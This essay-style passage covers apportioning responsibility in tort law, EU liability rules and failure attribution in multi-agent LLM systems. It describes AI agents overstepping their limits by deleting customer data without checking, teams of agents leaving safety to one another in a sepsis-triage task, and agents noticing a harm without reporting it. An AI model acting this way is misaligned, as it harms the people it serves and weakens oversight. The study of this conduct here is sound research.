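The court's decision matches a Shapley value with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Ferey and Dehez show that the same is true of the two-step method in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. The method first separates the damage into parts according to who caused them, then assigns percentages of responsibility within each part.

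This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ferey and Dehez also show that every acceptable division in a sequential case corresponds to some set of weights. With two wrongdoers, any decision that makes the first pay for at least the initial injury, and the two together pay exactly the total, is a weighted Shapley value, so only a very unusual ruling would have failed to match.

A flow measure fits the case just as well if the amputation counts as the trust's direct impact, the initial injury counts as the bank's, and the trust passes responsibility to the bank. At γ = 0.75, the trust keeps £84,006 and the bank bears the rest. The two methods give different splits once there are three wrongdoers in a row. The Shapley value with equal weights splits the last injury into thirds, which no constant γ can do. A constant γ of 0.5, for example, splits it into a half and two quarters.

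Courts also use counterfactuals that a flow measure lacks. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric*, a 1932 New Hampshire case, a boy fell from a bridge, grabbed an electric company's exposed wires and died. The court drastically reduced what the company owed because the fall would have seriously injured him anyway. A measure that started with the death as the company's direct impact would have missed the injury he would have suffered without the wires.

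*Axiomatic analysis of liability problems with rooted-tree networks in tort law* (Oishi, van der Laan and van den Brink, 2022) extends the sequential model to cases that branch. In its motivating example, inspired by a 1978 Japanese air pollution lawsuit, a government is at the root of a tree. One branch leads to a parent company and then to another company, and a second leads to a separate private company. The Shapley rule divides the damage added by each party equally among that party and everyone before it on its branch.

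Suppose the parent company adds damage of 20, the company below it 60 and the separate company 20, while the government adds none directly. The government pays 40, the parent 30, the company below it 20 and the separate company 10. Under the flow measure at γ = 0.5, with each party passing responsibility to the one before it, they would pay 35, 25, 30 and 10 respectively. The company below the parent, which did most of the damage, pays more under the flow measure because it keeps half of its direct impact.

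One of Oishi and colleagues' axioms is useful for settlements. If the last wrongdoer on a branch pays its share and leaves the case, the court can deduct the payment from the damage still to be divided and apply the rule again without changing anyone else's share. They also show that legal principles can conflict, since no rule can satisfy this axiom, require a certain minimum payment from every wrongdoer, and ensure that a change in one party's added damage affects only that party and those before it.

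Neither of these models describes the deletion, where two routes led to a single loss. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the Shapley value to cases with more causes than were needed to produce the harm. Napel and Welter (2022), in *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, recommend it for dividing the compensation owed by members of a price-fixing cartel.

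Researchers disagree about whether these divisions give wrongdoers good incentives. Ferey and Dehez point out that minimising the total cost of accidents may require the first wrongdoer to pay for both injuries and the second wrongdoer to pay in full for the second injury, as in the last row of the table. In *Webb*, payments would then exceed the loss by £112,008. They suggest choosing the division with the best incentives from among those that sum to the loss.

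According to *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, however, the Shapley value does give optimal incentives, essentially because the victim receives full compensation. In the simplest case, anyone who takes proper care pays nothing. Suppose carelessness by either of two agents is enough to cause a loss of 100, and taking care costs the first agent 70 and the second 20. If both are careless, each pays 50. The second will always take care, since 20 is less than 50. The first would then pay the full 100 if careless, so it takes care too.

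More generally, no agent in equilibrium pays more than its care would cost, because it could take care instead. If the payments cover the whole loss, the total cost therefore cannot exceed the cost of everyone taking care. This reasoning fails if careful agents also have to pay. A flow measure that charges everyone in the network, at fault or not, thus removes an important incentive to take care. It would be better to apply the measure only to agents who breached a duty.

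### Duties along the AI supply chain in the EU

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not negligent. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products.

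Under the Directive, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and went into it under the main manufacturer's control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer too. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. The Directive leaves how they split the liability among themselves largely to national rules on contribution.

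Suppose one company sold the deletion team as a product, another supplied the retriever, and the false report made the product defective. The customer could claim the full loss from either company. The operator's careless goal would not reduce what either company owed, because under the Directive a third party's conduct does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. The Directive would not normally cover the operator, since using a product does not make someone its manufacturer, but the operator might be liable under national negligence rules.

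The Directive protects only natural persons, and it covers the destruction of data only if the data were not used for professional purposes. It would help someone who lost family photographs but not a company such as PocketOS, which would have to rely on its contracts or on national law.

One provision lets a manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product agree not to seek reimbursement for defects in that software, if the software company was a small or very small enterprise. The manufacturer then bears the whole loss. This protects small developers, but the final payments may not match any measure of responsibility.

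Article 25 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, allocates duties for high-risk systems before any harm occurs. These systems include many used in recruitment and credit scoring. The provider, usually the developer, has most of the duties, such as managing risks and keeping technical documentation. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or makes another system high-risk by changing its purpose. Other deployers have lighter duties, such as following the instructions for use and arranging human oversight.

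If the operator took an agent team sold for general office work and used it to rank job applicants, the operator would probably become the provider. The original developer would no longer be the provider. It would still have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change of use. Component suppliers must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose AI models.

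The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most duties concerning high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties until no later than December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A company that relies on Article 25 therefore has to check which date applies to its type of system.

Neither law uses a numerical flow to divide responsibility. Under Article 25, the provider's whole role moves from one company to another. The Directive lets the victim claim everything from any liable company and contains no formula for what the companies then owe each other. The Commission's proposed directive on fault-based liability for AI had no such formula either, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

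Companies could still use a flow measure in their contracts. Those behind a team of agents could agree beforehand on a network, a retention rate and a procedure for removing relays, and use them to settle how much each owes after a loss. The agreement would bind only the companies that signed it, and the victim could still claim the full amount from any company liable under the Directive.

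## Measuring influence and tracing failures in teams of AI agents

The example supplied the direct impacts, arrows and weights used to calculate the flow shares for the deletion. For a real team of AI agents, an analyst has to get these inputs from records. The log must show who sent each message and which later steps used it. The analyst then has to turn that reliance into weights and decide whose act did the harm.

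*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts from the end of a failed run. It searches the last five steps for the latest one that answers the task, then works backwards through the steps whose output contributed to it. If the team ran out of time without answering, EMFA starts from the last step.

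That is a reasonable place to start a search but a poor definition of direct impact. If two agents pass an unsolved problem back and forth until time runs out, the agent that happens to act last keeps at least half of the responsibility at γ = 0.5. Dividing the direct impact between them would make more sense.

### Weights from logs and replays

EMFA uses a language model to turn the log into a graph whose arrows run from the step that produced some information to the step that used it. Reversing these arrows gives the layout of an influence network. *CoLFA* (2026) similarly uses handoffs between agents to decide which steps to examine together. Neither method measures how much one agent relied on another.

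The simplest way to get weights is to count messages. If the executor (E) had used six messages from the planner (P) and four from the retriever (R), the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4. But a greeting would count as much as the instruction to delete the data, and the planner could cut its weight to 0.2 by combining its six messages into one.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead scores agents by the content they produced, passed on and reused during the run. These scores may show that the executor acted on the planner's wording, but not whether it would have deleted the data anyway. A message's apparent source can also matter as much as its content. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that presented identical wrong claims either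 as a model's own thoughts or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Changing the source shifted the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Replay can test reliance directly. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps a run fixed up to a chosen step, changes something there and lets the agent continue. Repeating this many times shows how often the failure still occurs. The change can be a decision resampled from the same model, a forced action, a different tool result, an edited history or a different model.

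To find the executor's weights, we could rerun it with the planner's instruction or the retriever's report corrected. In the original deletion, correcting either one alone changes nothing, so both would get a weight of 0. The Shapley value of the two inputs would give each 0.5. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 could come from a less predictable executor, such as this invented one:

| Instruction from P | Report from R | Reruns that end in deletion |
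|---|---|---|
| Bad | False | 100% |
| Bad | Accurate | 80% |
| Sound | False | 60% |
| Sound | Accurate | 0% |

The bad instruction raises the deletion rate by 80 points if the report is accurate and by 40 if it is false, for an average of 60. The false report raises it by 60 points if the instruction is good and by 20 if it is bad, for an average of 40. Correcting only one input at a time would measure only the smaller effects, 40 and 20, and give weights of 0.67 and 0.33.

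Combining replay with a flow measure lets us test each agent separately. In a team of 20 agents with three inputs each, every agent has eight combinations of good and bad inputs, so there are 160 combinations to test. An exact Shapley value for the whole team could require checking about a million groups of agents. But separate tests don't show how faults in different parts of the team combine.

Shah tested the method on an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, because the run continues from there, so the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step lowers it to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing both steps lowers the probability of failure by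 only 0.91.

Shah's rule for naming a single step selects the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero. Here that is the second step, even though the first was equally necessary. The Shapley version estimates 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, close to the exact value of 0.455 for each.

A replay is informative only if it reproduces the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from runs in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. Copies restored from the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time and in 20 states when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed all the differences. None of these differences changed the final result, and the tests used a fixed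 set of actions instead of a language model, so they do not show how often such errors would lead to wrong attributions.

Shah notes that language models on shared servers can give different answers even with their randomness setting at zero, although a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed reproduces its answers exactly. Shah also leaves out real tools with side effects. An investigator cannot delete the customer's data again to see what the executor would do, so the replay needs a simulated storage system that behaves like the real one.

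### Counting the moves that one agent blocks

Vehicles and robots can influence one another by getting in the way. In 2023, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, proposed measuring this by how many safe moves one agent removes from another. They represent traffic on a grid where each agent can stay put or move up to four cells in any of four directions, which gives 17 possible moves. A move is feasible if it does not lead to a collision. The score of agent i with respect to agent j is

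(n − m)/n

where m is the number of feasible moves that j actually has, and n is the number it would have if i had made its expected move. George and colleagues call the expected move the *move de rigueur*. A score of 1 means that i left j with no safe move, and a negative score means that i gave j more room than expected. Scores below −1 count as −1.

In one example, two agents share a lane, with the first to the left of the second. If both stay put, the first has four feasible moves and the second has six. Instead, they move towards each other and collide. The first agent's move leaves the second with five feasible moves, so the first agent's score is (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17. The second agent's move leaves the first with three, so the second agent's score is (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25.

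The scores change if the expected move is one cell to the right:

| What the agents do | First agent, if expected to stay | Second agent, if expected to stay | First agent, if expected to move right | Second agent, if expected to move right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move apart | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Both move right | 0.17 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Move towards each other | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |

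The choice of norm can matter as much as what the agents did. In the bottom-row collision, both agents have positive scores if the norm is to stay put, but only the second does if the norm is that traffic should keep moving right. The metric needs a norm because a vehicle on the road cannot opt out of acting, and even standing still affects others.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extended the metric from grids to continuous space, where an action is an acceleration with a strength and a direction. The method divides the possible accelerations into small ranges, discards any range that could lead to a collision and adds up the rest. A robot can also use the score before it acts, to choose a path that leaves people more room.

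The original metric fails if two agents block the same moves. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, describe a robot and a pedestrian who both block the same two moves of another pedestrian. If either one had stayed put, the other would still have blocked both moves, so each scores 0. The 2026 version of the metric replaces the moves of a whole group at once, which shows that the robot and the first pedestrian together removed two options.

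George and colleagues then sort agents into tiers. Their algorithm searches first for individuals, then for groups of increasing size, whose expected moves would have left the affected agent with more moves available. These agents form the top tier. The next tier contains agents who would have freed further moves only if the top tier had also made its expected moves. In one example, the original metric identified one agent as restricting another, while the group version identified six, in three tiers. The tiers rank agents without assigning them shares of responsibility, but George and colleagues also calculate Shapley values from the group scores for comparison.

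A weakness of all three versions is that they count the options an agent lost without weighting them by usefulness. Blocking a driver's only route out of danger may therefore count no more than blocking an equally large set of pointless moves.

The metric covers one set of simultaneous moves at a time. Suppose one car pushes into an intersection and forces a second car to slow down, which restricts a third car behind it. The scores attribute the third car's lost options to the second car. A flow measure could use the scores as weights and pass part of the second car's responsibility to the car that pushed in.

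In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead start from an actual crash. For each moment before it, they calculate how much lower the probability of a crash would have been if a given group of vehicles had acted as safely as possible, assuming everyone drove safely afterwards. They then use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among the vehicles. They tested this in simulations of three real US crashes. Their method suits accident investigation better, while George and colleagues' metric can also measure influence when nothing went wrong.

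Counting options would work for software permissions, because denying an agent access to a delete command removes one of its options. It would not work for persuasion. In the deletion, the planner and the retriever left the executor free to refuse, so both would score 0.

### Auditing the agents that manage a network

*Closing the Responsibility Gap in AI-based Network Management* (Figetakis and Refaey, 2025) presents a simulated audit system for mobile networks in which AI agents from several operators control different parts of the same network. Its graph has three layers: the management agents, the network elements they control, and the end user. The system determines each element's responsibility by multiplying its influence on the user by its computing resources. It then adds up the responsibility of the elements an agent controls to get that agent's share.

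This is a simple flow measure. Responsibility for the user's experience passes through the elements to the agents behind them, and the elements keep none. It has no arrows between agents, so it cannot represent one agent misleading another.

The audit has two parts. In the first, a reinforcement-learning model uses a change's effects on the network to predict which agent made it. With three agents and eight elements, the best model was right in 96 of 100 tests, compared with about 33 for guessing. In the second, a separate neural network classifies the network's condition as poor, average or good, with 83 per cent accuracy. The strength of the neural network's internal connections then determines the agents' shares, which came to 33.9, 34.3 and 31.8 per cent.

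These shares are hard to interpret. If each element has the resource figure listed for its agent, the influence-times-resources formula gives about 45, 45 and 10 per cent at the start of the simulation. Resources changed during the run, so the final shares need not match these figures. But one would also expect three nearly equal shares if the neural network's connections contained little information about responsibility. A better test would give one agent a known, much larger effect and check whether the audit finds it. Identifying the agent would also be much easier if every operator had to log its changes, and the audit would then only have to measure the effects of those changes, which is harder.

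### Finding one culprit in a failed run

Most work on failures in teams of language-model agents tries to identify the one agent and one step responsible. The Who&When benchmark, released in 2025, established this approach. It contains 184 failed runs, 58 from a hand-built team called Magentic-One and 126 from teams that a program assembled. Experts agreed on the agent and step responsible for each failure.

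The benchmark's target is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This is the but-for test with a rule for choosing among several causes. In the original deletion, only the executor's fault passes the test. With the extra safeguard that made every fault necessary, all four would pass and the rule would select the earliest, so responsibility for the whole failure would move from the last agent in the chain to the first.

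The original methods, which simply asked a language model to read the log, performed poorly. Their best scores for identifying the right agent were 48.3 per cent on the hand-built team's failures and 59.5 per cent on the others. For identifying the right step, their best scores were 6.9 and 17.8 per cent. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) explains that a judge can score well on agents while misunderstanding the failure, because each run involves only a few agents. In that paper's tests on the hand-built team, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 per cent of cases but the right step in only 6.9 per cent.

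Later methods do better. Some train a model for the task. *AgenTracer*, for example, creates its training data by replaying runs and inserting faults. Others, including CHIEF and EMFA, first turn the log into a graph. EMFA uses its graph to select up to four candidate errors, then prompts a language model to judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. This is a counterfactual test, but EMFA relies on the model's prediction instead of executing the corrected run.

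Better models also help. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked recent models to read the logs step by step. Their results are in the last two rows:

| Method | Family | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Automatic: agent | Automatic: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgenTracer* | Trained on replays | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
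| GraphTracer | Trained, graph-guided | 69.7% | 28.0% | 67.4% | 44.4% |
| CHIEF | Graph | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | Graph and imagined correction | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Reading the log | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Reading the log | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |

The last two rows are not directly comparable with the others. They cover only 28 hand-built and 63 automatic runs, so the two models differ by a single run on hand-built steps. Still, current models that just read the log are about as accurate as an elaborate graph method built on the much older GPT-4o. An obvious next test would be to use EMFA with a current model.

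*ASCon* (2026), a trained model that combines information about each step with the agent's wider behaviour, correctly identified the responsible agent in 81.6 per cent of cases and the step in 63.9 per cent, but on different data. It would therefore still blame the wrong agent in nearly one in five cases. That may be acceptable for an engineer deciding where to look first, but not for charging someone for the failure.

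Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that it is impossible to tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it by reading a finished transcript. Replay-based methods try to solve this. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with a corrected version and recomputes the later steps that depend on it, or has a model predict the result if it cannot run them. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether the proposed intervention works when replayed, even if the intervention does not target the earliest cause. This is sensible for repairs, but the agent best placed to fix a problem may not be the one that created it.

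*Who&When Pro* builds a larger benchmark by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserting an error and letting the run continue until it fails. This produced 12,326 failures whose culprit is known because the researchers inserted the error. But since each failure comes from one inserted error, the benchmark cannot test whether a method divides responsibility well when several agents are at fault.

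Only a few methods, including Shah's, give shares. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines the Shapley value with causal inference from logs. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide a team's overall score into training rewards for individual agents. An analyst could also add weights and a retention rate to EMFA's graph and calculate flow shares, but could use Who&When only to check whether the agent with the largest share was the one the experts had chosen.

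### When each agent leaves safety to the others

Attributing a failure afterwards does little good if the agents could have prevented it but none saw preventing it as its job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

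One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The safety score was the proportion of sepsis cases the program caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but 5 points or less for two other models.

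The second task was to build a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task were therefore a poor guide to how safely a team of its copies would behave on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these three behaviours. For the news recommender, the adjustment explained only 16 per cent of the difference, which was not statistically significant. The behaviours were not randomly assigned, so the adjustment does not prove that they caused the gap.

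The researchers did randomly assign different ways of organising the teams. The table gives the average change in safety score compared with the basic team, in percentage points:

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

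The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program's safety and authorized to change any file. Naming one was enough for teams to match single agents on the sepsis task but made little difference on the news task. Combining the lead with a written statement of the safety requirements worked most reliably. The statement seems to have worked differently from the lead, by making agents more cautious without making them test more. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead brought teams of Opus 4.1 agents above the single agent's ethics score.

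On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Neither did having agents review one another's work. This is a reason to doubt that Floridi's default of full responsibility for everyone would make such teams safer, although he proposed it as a way to respond to outcomes after they happen.

The experiments also suggest that extra overseers help only if each knows what it is supposed to check. In the basic team, every coder could run the complete program and edit its files, so every coder was able to intervene. In their work on peer oversight, Mohsen and Naumov treat having several agents who could each prevent a harm as a safeguard. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that Naumov and Tao had earlier treated the same situation as diffusion of responsibility.

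In the deletion case, the designer could have told the monitor beforehand to check every destructive command. This would also make responsibility easier to assign afterwards. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reassigns a failure to a later verifier only if the verifier was explicitly responsible for catching the error. In a flow measure, the designer could set the weight of the arrow from the executor to the monitor before anyone knew who would benefit from changing it.

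The duty should not excuse the retriever, planner and operator, whose shares that arrow halved in the earlier example. Also, the experiments tested only instructions, so they provide no evidence that an AI agent would act more safely because it expected a measure to assign it a share of the harm.

### Hidden reasoning, copies and owners

Even a complete log of messages may not show what an agent noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model to label the agents' behaviour. The model could record that an agent had discovered a problem only if it could quote evidence from the transcript. An agent that noticed the harm but wrote nothing about it would look the same as one that missed it, although the difference matters a great deal for blame.

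Zheng and colleagues found that a model's answers can leave out information present inside it. Prompted in three different ways, a small Qwen model identified the right step in at most 14.3 per cent of the automatic runs, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity identified it in 47.6 per cent. An outside investigator usually cannot examine a commercial model this way, and finding the information inside a model would not prove that the model used it when it acted.

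Copies of one model create a different problem, because their mistakes are not independent. If the executor, planner and retriever all ran on a model that accepts claims too readily, they could all fail for the same reason. Shah's basic test, which redraws a decision from the same model, could then miss the fault, because redrawing has no effect if the model makes the same mistake every time. Forcing the correct action or swapping in a different model would reveal the fault.

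The shares can depend on whether one counts the copies separately, as with agents supplied by one company. The executor, planner and retriever together have a flow share of 85, leaving 15 for the operator. Their separate Shapley shares add up to 91.7, but if they count as one player, its share is 100 and the operator's is 0. It makes sense to keep the copies separate when deciding which role to repair, but they should count as one when deciding whether to replace the model.

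Figetakis and Refaey argue that AI agents themselves, rather than the network as a whole, should be culpable. That may help identify the faulty component, but a program cannot compensate anyone. If the measure is to determine payments, the agents' shares of responsibility have to pass to people or firms, subject to the legal rules on liability.

One option is to set the retention rate to 0 for software, so that responsibility keeps moving until it reaches a person or firm. Suppose the executor, planner and retriever each come from a different company, and the retriever now passes responsibility to its supplier instead of to itself. The operator would bear 60 and the retriever's supplier 40. The executor's supplier would bear nothing, although its agent deleted the data without checking.

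It is better to calculate the agents' shares first and then assign each share to whoever is answerable for that agent. If suppliers are answerable for their agents, the executor's supplier would bear 50, the retriever's 20 and the planner's 15, and the operator would keep the remaining 15. A company that configured an agent badly or gave it excessive permissions might deserve part of the supplier's share. The log of messages between agents would not be enough to decide this, so the companies would also need records of who chose the model, wrote its instructions and set its permissions.
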